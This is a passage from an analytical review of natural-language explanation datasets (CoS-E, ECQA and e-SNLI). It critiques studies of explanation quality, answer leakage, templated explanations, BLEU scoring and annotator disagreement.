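People got about two-thirds of the model's BLEU score on e-SNLI and about a tenth of it on CoS-E. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) reports that the e-SNLI score allows for two references per item, while CoS-E has one. Inference explanations also tend to reuse words from the two sentences, which makes overlap easier. These differences, along with legitimate variation between people, would lower a human's score on CoS-E even if every reference were good, but they seem unlikely to lower it to 0.51. The noise probably accounts for much of the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much. The researchers could have found out by rescoring their explanations on only the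 items whose references the raters had accepted.

### Are the model's explanations better than the references?

The ratings do not depend on the references, so they are better evidence than BLEU. On CoS-E, raters accepted the model's explanations almost twice as often as the workers' reference explanations, even though the model answered about one question in six incorrectly and the references always explain the correct answer. Narang and colleagues attribute the result to noise in the references. This is plausible, because a model can learn from noisy explanations without copying the worst ones.

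With only 100 examples per dataset, however, the ratings are imprecise. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 to 25.5 points for the 14-point difference on CoS-E and about 2 to 22 for the 12-point difference on e-SNLI (our calculation). In both cases, the true advantage could be large or almost zero. *WT5?!* does not report the agreement between raters or the number of examples that the researchers explained by hand. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 0.51.

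Schuff and colleagues repeated the e-SNLI ratings with another 100 sentence pairs, half of which needed a lot of outside knowledge. Each explanation got five ratings, and they discarded the responses of workers who finished in under five minutes, 31% of the total. They found no significant difference between the references and any of the seven models they tested, including WT5-11B. This makes the 12-point lead look fragile, though it does not prove that the explanations are equally good. Schuff and colleagues ask whether the cause is a superhuman model or noisy references, and suggest that e-SNLI may no longer distinguish between strong models.

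Sun and colleagues found the opposite of the CoS-E result with a smaller model. They trained T5-Base to write CoS-E explanations. On 120 questions, raters found background knowledge that helped to answer the question in 46% of the workers' explanations and 38% of the model's. The two studies are compatible, because T5-Base is about a fiftieth of the size of WT5-11B, Sun and colleagues neither gave it the right answer nor trained it to choose one first, and an explanation can support an answer without adding knowledge. But training on the reference explanations clearly does not give every model an advantage over them.

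Such percentages were unstable in the same study. Raters found background knowledge in only 30% of the CoS-E explanations when they saw them next to better ones from ECQA, the more careful set for the same questions, but in 46% when they saw explanations for the same 120 items next to the model's. They apparently judged each explanation partly by the one beside it. The 16% and 30% in *WT5?!* are therefore more useful as a comparison than as a measure of how many explanations are acceptable.

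Narang and colleagues conclude that WT5-11B performs at "a human or super-human level" at explaining as well as classifying. This claims too much for CoS-E, where the model exceeded a low human baseline. Raters rejected 84% of the workers' explanations and 70% of the model's. The researchers also describe the ratings of the model's and workers' explanations as similar on every dataset except e-SNLI, although the gap on CoS-E is larger than on e-SNLI.

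### One hundred explanations or ten thousand

Explanations are expensive to collect, so Narang and colleagues tested how many WT5-11B needs. They removed most of the explanations from the training data but kept all the answers. On CoS-E, accuracy and BLEU stayed flat as the number of explanations fell to 100, about 1% of the training set. They read some of the explanations this model generated and found them similar in quality to those from the model trained on the full set.

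This can be read in at least three ways:

- T5 could already explain. It had read a great deal of text in which people give reasons, and needed a few examples only to learn the format.
- CoS-E has little to teach. After the first hundred explanations, the rest are too inconsistent to add anything.
- BLEU can't detect the improvement. The extra explanations did help, but the noisy references hid it.

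There is good evidence for the first reading. With only 100 e-SNLI explanations to train on, WT5-11B beat the previous best BLEU score of 27.6. It could also explain its answers to CoS-E questions after training only on e-SNLI explanations. Asked where to get a bass fiddle, it answered "music store" and wrote "A bass fiddle is an instrument", a better reason than many CoS-E workers gave. But the researchers chose which examples from this test to publish, and the model did not always produce an explanation.

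If the first reading fully explained the flat CoS-E score, the e-SNLI score should have stayed flat too, but it fell gradually as the researchers removed explanations. Jang and Lukasiewicz found the same contrast when they trained T5-Base to write an answer and an explanation together. On e-SNLI, BLEU rose from 25.91 with a tenth of the explanations to 27.68 with all of them. On CoS-E, it was 4.98 with 30% and 4.96 with all. This points to a problem with CoS-E, either as training data or as a standard for evaluation.

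Another of their results complicates this. When they trained a separate model to write the explanation given the answer, BLEU on CoS-E rose from 5.16 with 30% of the explanations to 6.60 with all of them, so the remaining explanations contain something a model can learn. That may be useful knowledge or the workers' stock phrases, since both would raise BLEU. BERTScore fell slightly over the same range, from 83.71 to 83.52, which is hard to reconcile with a real improvement.

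The obvious test is to repeat the experiment with cleaner explanations of the same questions. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues came close in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023), where they used the WT5 recipe to train T5-Base on ECQA. The model's BLEU score was 16.25 with all 7,598 training examples and 9.77 with 500. This drop overstates the benefit of more good explanations, because the researchers also cut the answers to 500. The model's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 34.3%, so it was often explaining the wrong option. A version that received the answer as input scored 18.8 with all the data and 16.3 with 500 examples, so most of the original drop came from choosing the wrong answer more often. Narang and colleagues avoided this problem with WT5 by keeping every answer in the training data.

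The first reading seems to explain most of the CoS-E result, since a model that knows the answer can learn to explain it from a few hundred examples. But the score on ECQA still rose by 2.5 points with more data, while WT5's score on CoS-E did not change. The poor quality of CoS-E, in training or in scoring, is a likely reason for that difference.

This does not show that 100 explanations are enough to satisfy readers. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) trained models of about 3 billion parameters on 48 examples and had people rate the explanations from 0 to 100. The raters saw only explanations of correct answers, yet the models averaged 41.6 on e-SNLI and 34.2 on ECQA, against 77.4 and 70.9 for the human references. The comparison is loose because these models were smaller than WT5-11B and had only 48 answers to learn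 from. Narang and colleagues had no outside raters compare the explanations from the 100-example model with those from the full one. They judged the two equally good from their own reading of the output and from a BLEU score that stayed flat, measured against references they had called nonsensical.

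## ECQA: testing a cleaner replacement for CoS-E

The year after Narang and colleagues criticized the reference explanations in CoS-E, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) at IIT Delhi and IBM Research published new ones. Their paper, *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, introduces ECQA, which covers the same 10,962 questions as CoS-E. Because the questions and answers are the same, comparing the two datasets is close to an experiment on explanation quality.

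### How Aggarwal and colleagues made ECQA

The team first defined a good explanation as one that contains every fact the answer depends on, gives a reason against each wrong option, leaves out anything redundant, and reads as a coherent paragraph.

One question is about where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The answer is "air", and the wrong options are "outside", "park", "roof" and "tree". The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA annotator first listed separate facts, including that a frisbee is a disc designed to skim through the air, that it can be outside or in a park when nobody is playing, and that it can be on a roof or in a tree after play. The annotator then combined these facts into a paragraph.

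Aggarwal and colleagues hired a private firm with its own annotators instead of posting the task on Mechanical Turk. They controlled quality in several ways:

- Annotators had to write at least one fact for every option, in simple sentences.
- One annotator handled all the questions about a given concept, which sped up the work and prevented contradictions between explanations.
- A separate team at the firm checked the explanations, and the researchers made random checks of their own.
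- Annotators marked 32 questions as ambiguous, and the researchers left these out of their experiments. CoS-E workers could not do this.

The researchers do not report the cost, saying only that annotators received "proper remuneration", but the amount of writing is a rough guide. An average ECQA question has 6.3 facts of about ten words each and a paragraph of 49.5 words, or about 114 words. CoS-E has 6.8 words per question, so ECQA required about 17 times as much writing (our calculation).

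Three judges then rated the facts for 100 questions each. They gave full marks to the reasons for the right answer in 83% of cases and to the reasons against the wrong options in 67%. Three other judges compared ECQA with CoS-E on 100 questions. They preferred ECQA overall 92% of the time and CoS-E 0.3% of the time. Two of the criteria, completeness and refuting the wrong options, favoured ECQA because only its annotators had been asked to meet them. But the judges found ECQA less redundant in 76% of cases, even though its explanations are seven times as long.

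Refutations may have scored lower because some wrong options are hard to rule out. Sun and colleagues reproduce a question about what kids had done when they didn't clean up afterwards. The correct answer is "play with toys", and one wrong option is "disneyland". The ECQA annotator rejects Disneyland because "every kid seems to clean up completely after their visit", which sounds made up to fill a required field. The full ECQA explanation is still better than the one in CoS-E, which reads "Diana play with New Toy Bus".

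### How readers judged the two datasets

Sun and colleagues ran the main independent comparison, but their paper's abstract and introduction give conflicting figures. In the abstract, 88% of ECQA explanations add background information and 93% of CoS-E explanations do not. In the introduction, 93% of ECQA explanations and 12% of CoS-E explanations do, so the figures below come from the paper's tables.

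In the first study, Mechanical Turk workers saw 120 questions, each with its answer and its ECQA and CoS-E explanations. They judged whether each explanation added background knowledge that helped to answer the question and whether it leaked the answer. Three workers judged each question. By majority vote, 85.8% of the ECQA explanations added helpful background knowledge, compared with 30.0% of the CoS-E ones.

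The CoS-E figure was higher when workers saw the explanations next to ones generated by a model trained on the same dataset, but the ECQA figure was lower.

| Human explanations | Shown next to | Add knowledge | Leak the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | CoS-E | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| ECQA | Model trained on ECQA | 62.6% | 89.2% |
| CoS-E | ECQA | 30.0% | 43.3% |
| CoS-E | Model trained on CoS-E | 45.8% | 51.7% |

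ECQA's lead in background knowledge shrinks from 56 points to 17. The smaller figure probably understates the difference, because the ECQA explanations had stronger competition from the model. The leakage figures are also uncertain, since workers often disagreed about leaks. Fleiss's kappa for leaks, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.26 in ECQA and 0.30 in CoS-E.

A second study compared the explanations with deliberately empty ones instead of asking about background knowledge directly. The researchers wrote empty explanations for 100 questions, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." Workers then chose which version they would use to explain the answer to a child or a foreigner. For CoS-E, they rejected both versions 92% of the time and chose the empty one slightly more often than the original (5% against 3%). For ECQA, they chose the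 original 73% of the time and the empty version 9%, accepted either 4% of the time, and rejected both 14%. So ECQA explanations are usually useful, but about a quarter were not clearly better than an empty one.

### The audit of CoS-E

One of the researchers also read all 1,221 CoS-E validation explanations and sorted them by whether they add knowledge and whether they leak the answer. As a check, three colleagues independently sorted 100 of them, and the kappa for agreement was 0.65 on knowledge and 0.84 on leakage.

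| Adds knowledge | Leaks the answer | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 59 (4.83%) | Why a punctured basketball is not full of air: "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" |
| Yes | Yes | 82 (6.72%) | Where to get great coffee: "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" |
| No | No | 533 (43.65%) | Why someone would like a large house: "This word is most relevant" |
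| No | Yes | 547 (44.80%) | Where to find a cheap book: "discount shop retail shop" |

In total, 88.45% of the explanations add no background knowledge. "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears 119 times in the validation set, making up 9.7% of its explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 529 occurrences overall, so by our calculation the sentence is roughly twice as common in validation as in training. This noise is therefore more common in the explanations that researchers use as references.

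### What the reported training gains mean

Sun and colleagues then tested whether explanations help a model choose the right answer. They trained T5-Base on all the questions and varied the share that came with explanations from 5% (about 490) to 100%. At test time, the model received the question, the options and a human explanation, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

To control for leakage, the researchers reported accuracy separately for the four groups in their audit. The most important result is for the 59 explanations that add knowledge without leaking the answer.

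| CoS-E explanation given at test time | Trained without explanations | Trained with 5% of explanations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no leak | 40.68% | 59.89% | 19.2 |
| Knowledge and leak | 46.34% | 87.40% | 41.1 |
| Leak, no knowledge | 46.80% | 89.03% | 42.2 |
| Neither | 45.97% | 54.72% | 8.8 |

The abstract reports gains of 47.22% for CoS-E and 57.14% for ECQA, both relative to the starting accuracy. On CoS-E, accuracy rose 19.2 percentage points, or about 11 questions out of 59, from 40.68%. On ECQA, it rose 31.4 points, from 54.95% to 86.35%.

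Both gains are measured from a baseline that is too low. Sun and colleagues describe 40.68% as the accuracy "without rationales", but the model received explanations at test time. It had never seen any in training, and the unfamiliar text lowered its accuracy. The same model got 57.00% of all the validation questions right without explanations and only 46.11% with them. Some of the 19.2 points therefore come from the model learning to handle the extra text without losing accuracy.

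The last row of the table gives an idea of how much, since accuracy rose by 8.8 points even though those explanations contain nothing useful. After subtracting this from the other rows, background knowledge adds about 10 points and a leaked answer about 33. Knowledge adds nothing when the answer has leaked. The estimate for knowledge is rough, because 10 points is only about six questions and the accuracy of the 5% models on this group had a standard deviation of 5 points across three training runs.

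Another problem with the ECQA gain is that the abstract presents it as a result after controlling for leakage. The researchers only shuffled the sentences in ECQA's explanations and did not sort the explanations as they had sorted CoS-E's, even though workers had found leaks in 83.3% of them.

Yao and colleagues show how much such a gain depends on the baseline. They also gave ECQA explanations to a T5-Base that had never trained on any, but they arranged the input differently, and accuracy rose from 57.2% to 74.6% instead of falling. After training with explanations, it reached 98.9%. The gain would be 33% by Sun and colleagues' method, even though the final accuracy is higher than theirs.

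QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions about how quantities relate, provides better evidence that knowledge helps without leakage. One question asks whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. The accompanying statement says that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier, so the model still has to work out which substance is denser. T5 got 70.88% right without the statements and 81.51% after training with all of them. After training with only 5% of them, it got 67.86%, worse than with none. Sun and colleagues say that their finding about 5% generalizes to QuaRTz, but this is true only in comparison with an untrained model whose accuracy the statements had reduced to 38.27%, below chance.

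### Does better training data make a better model?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the quality of explanations matters for training. Models trained and tested on ECQA score much higher than models trained and tested on CoS-E, but this comparison changes both the training and the test explanations. The results also include models trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

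| Explanations in training | Tested with CoS-E | Tested with shuffled ECQA | Tested without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.11% | 54.95% | 57.00% |
| All of CoS-E | 78.46% | 64.46% | 48.24% |
| All of ECQA, shuffled | 67.32% | 96.56% | 38.08% |

Each model did best with the kind of explanation it had trained on. If better training explanations simply made better models, the ECQA model would have done best on both datasets. Even on the 59 clean CoS-E explanations, the model trained on 5% of CoS-E beat the one trained on 5% of ECQA, by 59.89% to 51.41%. These results are good evidence that better explanations help at test time but only weakly suggest that they help in training.

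Without explanations at test time, both models did worse than one trained without them, and the ECQA model did worst. The ECQA model seems to have learned to look for the answer in the explanation instead of working it out from the question. This kind of training does not help a model answer new questions for which no explanations exist.

ECQA also differs from CoS-E in length, style and leakage, so even clearly better results with ECQA would not have shown that quality was the cause. A cleaner experiment would train one model on good CoS-E explanations and another on the same number chosen at random. Sun and colleagues varied the number of CoS-E explanations they used but not their quality.

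Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* Instead of training the models, they put six solved examples in the prompt and gave no explanation for the question being asked. On ECQA, average accuracy was 79.1% with no explanations in the examples, 77.3% with ECQA's human explanations and 79.9% with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. Attaching human explanations to the wrong examples changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on ECQA but lowered it by 10.6 points on e-SNLI. The models apparently already knew how to answer ECQA's questions and had little to learn from its human explanations.

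### Training on generated explanations

Sun and colleagues also trained T5-Base to write explanations from the question and options, once on CoS-E and once on ECQA. Workers found background knowledge in 41.7% of the ECQA version's explanations, compared with 62.6% of the human-written ones.

The researchers call generated explanations a weaker training signal, but the difference is small. A model trained on 20% of the generated CoS-E explanations and tested with human ones scored 77.45%, about the same as one trained on human explanations (77.23%). When all the explanations were used for training, the model trained on generated ones scored about 2 points lower on CoS-E and 3 or 4 points lower on ECQA.

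The generated explanations were much worse at test time, as Wiegreffe and colleagues had found for CoS-E. Models trained on all the generated explanations and given generated explanations in the test scored about 44% with either dataset, 13 points below the model that used no explanations. Without being given the right answer, T5 again wrote explanations for wrong options. For example, it wrote that adults use glue sticks in a classroom when the answer was "office". Training on ECQA made T5's explanations longer and more informative to readers, but did not stop it from explaining wrong options.

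### The order of the sentences

ECQA explanations always discuss the correct option first, so a model can find the answer by checking which option is discussed first. To measure this shortcut, Sun and colleagues trained T5 on 5% of the explanations in their original order. It scored 93.94% on test explanations in the same order but only 76.66% when they shuffled the sentences.

The researchers fix this by splitting each explanation into sentences and shuffling them before training. A model trained on 5% of the shuffled explanations scored 86.65% on the original order and 86.35% on the shuffled order, so it no longer relied on position. They recommend shuffling ECQA for all model training.

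Shuffling makes sense for a classifier that reads explanations, but not for a model that has to write them. A shuffled explanation may open with "All the other options are incorrect" before mentioning any option, and so lose the coherence that Aggarwal and colleagues asked for.

Shuffling also doesn't reduce leakage. Workers who saw only an ECQA explanation picked the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 43% for CoS-E. This follows from ECQA's design, since an explanation that rules out four of the five options gives away the fifth, whatever order its statements are in. But leakage doesn't explain all of ECQA's advantage, because it still scores well above CoS-E on a measure that Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed in *RORA* to discount leaked answers.

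### Replacing the dataset or repairing it

The alternative to ECQA was to filter CoS-E and keep only the good explanations. If the training explanations are like the ones in the audit, about 1,100 of the 9,741 add background knowledge. That might be enough for training, since T5 learned to use explanations from about 490 random ones, but someone would have to read all 9,741 to find the useful ones. For scoring, filtering would leave only 141 of the 1,221 validation explanations, so new explanations were the better choice.

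Aggarwal and colleagues divided ECQA's questions at random into new training, validation and test sets. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ecqa"* lists 2,194 test questions, while CommonsenseQA has 1,221 validation questions. At least 973 of the ECQA test questions must therefore come from CommonsenseQA's original training set. If a model was trained on that set, its training data included their answers, and researchers who test it on ECQA will overestimate how well it answers new questions.

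Like CoS-E, ECQA has only one reference explanation per question. Aggarwal and colleagues compared several similarity measures with human judgments and dropped BLEU because it agreed with them least. The best measure, a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing, correlated at 0.60 with human judgments. Researchers still use ECQA for automatic scoring. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses it to evaluate Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports BLEU and BERTScore against ECQA's explanations.

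The length of the new references is itself a problem when scoring with BLEU. The sentence about air and holes, one of the best in CoS-E, has 12 words. Against an ECQA reference of average length, the brevity penalty alone would limit its score to about 0.04 out of 1, even if every word matched (our calculation). To score well, a model has to write about 50 words and discuss the wrong options, whether or not a reader needs that detail.

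## e-SNLI: errors, templates and legitimate disagreement

ECQA's creators got cleaner explanations by hiring a private firm. Three years earlier, Camburu and colleagues had collected e-SNLI on Mechanical Turk and relied on stricter rules instead. Their dataset is much cleaner than CoS-E, but researchers disagree about how many of its explanations are bad, largely because they disagree about what makes a good explanation of an inference label.

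### Rules for the workers

Each e-SNLI worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation. CoS-E workers followed the same two steps, but the e-SNLI browser checks also tested whether the explanation used the highlights. The explanation had to contain at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way, and some words the worker had not highlighted, since a correct explanation should state a link between the key words. It also needed at least three words and could not copy the premise or the hypothesis. A worker who pasted "rivers flow trough valleys" under every item would almost always have failed these checks.

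Some of the rules depended on the label.

| Label | Words to highlight | What a correct explanation had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that is not in the premise |
| Neutral | Only words in the hypothesis | At least one thing that the premise leaves open |
| Contradiction | At least one in each sentence | At least one conflict |

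The rule for neutral pairs stopped workers from explaining the wrong sentence. In one pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a yellow plastic swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The pair is neutral because the premise doesn't establish that the two are related, and the worker wrote "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The hypothesis also omits the colour of the swing, but this doesn't affect the label.

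Camburu and colleagues also asked for self-contained explanations, preferring "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that this was a choice about the dataset and that an explanation can be valid without being self-contained.

The e-SNLI paper reports 6,325 workers with an average of 860 explanations each, and Wiegreffe and Marasović cite this average as a sign that the pool of annotators was too small. The average must be a mistake, because it would mean 5.4 million explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs. The true average is below 100. Their worry may still be justified, since the e-SNLI paper also reports a standard deviation of 403. If that figure is right, at least one worker wrote more than 1,700 explanations (our calculation).

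### The audit

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, from 0 for incorrect to 1 for correct. An explanation that gave only some of the necessary reasons was scored by the fraction it gave. The error rate was 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction.

The overall error rate of 9.62% looks too low given the rates for the three labels. The labels in e-SNLI are about equally common, with 345 entailment, 327 neutral and 330 contradiction pairs in the random sample of 1,002 items in *LiTEx*. With that mix, the three error rates average about 12%. An overall rate as low as 9.62% would require a sample with at most one entailment pair in five. Outside readers may also judge the explanations more harshly than the dataset's creators did, since raters in the WT5 study rejected 22 of 100 e-SNLI references. Even so, e-SNLI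 is far cleaner than CoS-E, where the study's raters rejected 84 of 100.

Entailment has the highest error rate partly because an explanation must give every reason needed, while one good reason earns full marks for a neutral or contradictory pair. In one entailment pair, three young men in hoods stand in a street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three hood-wearing people pose for a picture. A model's explanation, "three young men are people", got a third of a point because it gave one of the three reasons needed. Workers also had an incentive to write less, so they often stopped after the first reason.

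Many entailment pairs also leave nothing to explain, as in Tan's example of the men at the festival. The audit counted as errors explanations that only repeated the hypothesis.

### Which templates are empty

While grading, Camburu and colleagues kept finding explanations that a program could have written by copying both sentences into a fixed frame. Typical frames were "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment, "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral, and "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradiction. They compiled a list of such templates, 56 by the count of Wiegreffe and Marasović, and used it to filter the whole dataset:

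1. Fill each template with the item's own premise and hypothesis.
2. Compute the edit distance between the result and the worker's explanation, which is the number of characters one would have to add, delete or change to turn one into the other.
3. If the distance is less than 10, have the item annotated again.

The filter caught 11% of the explanations.

Wiegreffe and Marasović question whether every explanation that follows a template is uninformative. They cite a later study in which Camburu and others found that e-SNLI explanations still largely follow 28 templates after the re-annotation, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Camburu and others called this a "natural consequence of the task and dataset". Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that researchers first run a pilot study to see how people explain a task and, if good explanations share a structure, build it into the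 collection.

Two e-SNLI explanations show where each side is right.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background. | A woman is playing an instrument. | A violin is an instrument. |
| Four people are bandaging a head wound. | People are bandaging an injured head. | People are bandaging an injured head wound. |

The violin explanation follows the pattern "an X is a Y", which must occur thousands of times in the dataset. It is still a good explanation, because the writer had to find the one pair of words on which the inference depends. The bandaging explanation only repeats the hypothesis. It is useful to distinguish templates with gaps for single words or phrases, which the writer has to choose, from templates with gaps for whole sentences, which anyone can copy. Most of the 56 filtered templates have gaps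 for whole sentences, so Camburu and colleagues mostly removed the right ones.

Edit distance is a crude way to find templated explanations. The bandaging explanation is only six characters longer than the hypothesis, and the bare hypothesis is on the list of templates, so the filter should have caught it. Perhaps the filter caught an earlier version, and the second worker wrote this one. Shortened templates also get through. One example Camburu and colleagues chose to illustrate the dataset is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This is "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" without the man's orange vest, and that omission alone accounts for 18 edits, enough to get past the filter.

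Even good templates can inflate BLEU scores, because the fixed words match the reference even when the words filled in are wrong. *LiTEx* uses two sentences about height to illustrate different kinds of reasoning. In the table below, the reference is the first sentence, "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time". The candidates are the second sentence and one we wrote about age instead of height.

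| Candidate | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Brevity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man cannot be both old and young at the same time. | 10/12 | 7/11 | 5/10 | 3/9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Tall and short are not the same. | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0.49 | 0 |

The irrelevant sentence scores high because of its template, and the relevant one scores zero. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of these explanations learns the templates well, which may partly explain why WT5 outscored people on e-SNLI.

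### Explanations that give away the label

Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. It was right 96.83% of the time on the test set. A similar network given the premise and hypothesis but no explanation got about 84%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations are bad. An explanation of why two things conflict will usually say that they conflict, and asking for self-contained explanations made this more likely. The kind of reasoning also depends on the label: in *LiTEx*, explanations that point out something the premise doesn't mention mostly belong to neutral pairs, and those based on a logical conflict mostly belong to contradictions. But the wording alone can also reveal the label. "A woman is a person" could support either an entailment or a contradiction, whereas "does not mean" almost always signals a neutral pair. The 96.83%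 doesn't show how much of the classifier's success came from such phrases.

Because the figure was so high, Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation and had the classifier pick the label from that explanation alone. They hoped this would make a correct label more likely to rest on the right reasons. The table compares two versions of this design with their first model, which predicted the label before explaining it. The "attention" version could draw on individual words of the two sentences while writing the explanation.

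| Model | Label accuracy | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | 83.96% | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The last column covers only those of the first 100 test items that the model labeled correctly. Writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by about two points and greatly improved the explanations. The three models' BLEU scores were in the correct order, but the attention model scored 5 points above the human score of 22.51 even though more than a third of its explanations were wrong.

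Those wrong explanations still led the classifier to the right label. In one test item, three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside it. The explanation generated by the model without attention was that the fact that the firemen "are putting out of a subway station" does not imply that they are putting out a fire. The first half makes no sense and the explanation got a grade of 0, but "doesn't imply" was presumably enough for the classifier to correctly predict "neutral". The explanation also follows one of the templates that Camburu and colleagues had tried to remove from the training data.

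A model can therefore satisfy the classifier during training by learning which phrases go with which label. If explanations are scored by whether a reader can recover the label from them, a high score is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

Another experiment shows that human graders give a model little credit for phrasing alone. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks that saw only the hypothesis. One got 66 of 100 labels right, because certain words in SNLI hypotheses tend to occur with certain labels, such as "sleeping" with contradictions. The other wrote explanations and scored only 6.83 out of 100. A model therefore usually needs the premise to explain a label correctly, though it can often predict the label without it. They did not report a BLEU score for the second network, which would have shown how high a model can score on BLEU from phrasing alone.

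The models also generalized poorly to other text. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset with more varied writing, the label-first model chose the right label 57% of the time, but only 1.92% of its explanations for those items were correct. Most were nonsense or off-topic. These were small networks from 2018, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

### Explanations as logical arguments

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, used a stricter test than the audit by asking whether the correct answer follows logically from the explanation. They applied it to only the entailment pairs from e-SNLI and to two sets of science questions, WorldTree and QASC, whose explanations combine several facts.

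1. Treat the premise and the explanation as the premises of an argument, and the hypothesis as its conclusion.
2. Translate all of them into first-order logic. "A violin is an instrument", for example, becomes "for every x, if x is a violin, then x is an instrument".
3. Check whether the conclusion follows, and put the argument in one of five classes.

The table gives the percentage of explanations in each class.

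| Class | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every premise is needed | 31.37 | 12.24 | 17.65 | 20.42 |
| Valid, but with redundant premises | 31.37 | 26.53 | 7.84 | 21.91 |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would fix it | 17.65 | 38.78 | 21.57 | 26.00 |
| Invalid because of a slip in logic, such as confusing "some" with "all" | 9.80 | 6.12 | 17.65 | 11.19 |
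| Invalid, with no argument that the researchers could make out | 9.80 | 16.33 | 35.29 | 20.47 |

In e-SNLI, 62.74% of the explanations are valid arguments. Valentino and colleagues' conclusion that most explanations are invalid is true only of the average across datasets. The study describes samples of 100 items per dataset, but the e-SNLI percentages correspond exactly to 16, 16, 9, 5 and 5 items out of 51. With 51 items, the 95% confidence interval for the 31.37% in the first row runs from about 20% to 45% (our calculation). Two researchers classified the explanations and agreed on 75% of the e-SNLI items that both judged.

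The obvious objection is Tan's point that everyday explanations always leave steps out. One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation lists half a dozen facts about plants, environments and inherited characteristics, but it still fails, partly because it omits a premise no student would need to hear: whatever a change in the environment affects, the environment affects. Valentino and colleagues themselves attribute the missing premises to people taking shared knowledge for granted. If we accept e-SNLI explanations that lack only a plausible premise, the share of acceptable ones rises from 63% to 80%.

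Validity is also too easy to achieve. The explanation about bandaging an injured head wound counts as valid because it repeats its conclusion, and a conclusion always follows from itself. Valentino and colleagues say that such repetition is common in the second row of the table. The template "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", which Camburu and colleagues removed as uninformative, would even belong in the best class, because the hypothesis follows from the premise and the implication, and the argument usually needs both. The test is good at finding explanations that contain a mistake, which make up roughly a fifth of the e-SNLI sample, but it can't show that the others explain anything.

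### Errors and disagreement

If only 10% or 20% of e-SNLI explanations are wrong, errors can't be the main reason that human explanations get such low BLEU scores against each other. The human score of 22.51 comes from comparing one explanation with two others for the same item. With an error rate of 9.62%, all three are good about 74% of the time, assuming that errors are independent. Even if the rest of the items scored zero, the good items would average only about 30 out of 100 (our calculation, which treats BLEU as an average over items). If we instead use the 22% of explanations that the WT5 raters rejected as the error rate, the average is about 47. Most of the gap between these averages and 100 must come from people explaining the same label in different words or for different reasons.

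*LiTEx* supports this, since 61.2% of its e-SNLI items have explanations with more than one type of reasoning (78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral). Entailment has both the most errors and the most variety, perhaps because workers each gave only one reason when several were necessary, and chose different ones. The categories seem fairly reliable: one annotator sorted all the explanations, and a second agreed closely on a separate batch of 201, with a kappa of 0.86. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) applies the same categories to two other datasets in which annotators also chose different labels.

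*LiTEx* doesn't check whether the explanations are correct, so some of the variety it reports may be error. In one example, a person stands outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that a person is near a pile of coconuts. One worker wrote that being with the pile implies being near it. Another wrote that a person standing near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside, which is an argument for a different conclusion. The two explanations belong to different categories, so the item counts as varied reasoning.

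Separating errors from legitimate disagreement requires someone to judge the explanations, as the four annotators of VariErr NLI did. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if its supporters later rejected all of their own explanations for it. Before this check, the 500 items had 878 labels, counting each label once per item, which is 378 more than one per item. The check removed 129 labels, so about two-thirds of the extra ones remained. Using the other annotators' judgments instead leaves 642 labels and only about 38% of the extra ones.

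The choice of judge can also change whether a single explanation counts as an error. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the premise gives no maximum. Another chose "contradiction" because the price given is 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected this explanation, which makes it an error by the definition of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, but two of the other three accepted it, so a majority vote among them would make it a legitimate opinion.

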